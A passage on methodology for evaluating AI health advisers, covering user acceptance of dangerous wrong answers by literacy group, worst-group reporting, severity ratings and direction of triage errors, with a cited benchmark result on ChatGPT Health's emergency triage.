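| Accepted a wrong answer that could cause serious harm | 18% (13–23) | 8% (4–12) | 10% (7–13) |

Without the first row, readers couldn't tell discernment from general doubt. The columns use tested literacy, not self-ratings.

An evaluation should also report the worst group's result separately, since an overall rate of 82% would hide the fact that this group accepts 90% of wrong answers. But testers should choose the groups beforehand. If ten groups of 50 people all have a true acceptance rate of 80%, the worst of them will typically appear to accept about 89% by chance. If testers find a bad result in a group they hadn't planned to examine, they should repeat the test with new people from that group before announcing it.

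Severity should have its own row because groups with similar acceptance rates can differ in how many dangerous answers they accept. In the table, people with low literacy accept only slightly more wrong answers than everyone else, but more than twice as many dangerous ones. Experts could rate the possible harm of each wrong answer before the experiment, without knowing who will believe it.

Evaluations should also record the direction of each error, because a single accuracy score would count a needless trip to the doctor the same as an untreated heart attack. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 65% of cases that people could have managed at home.
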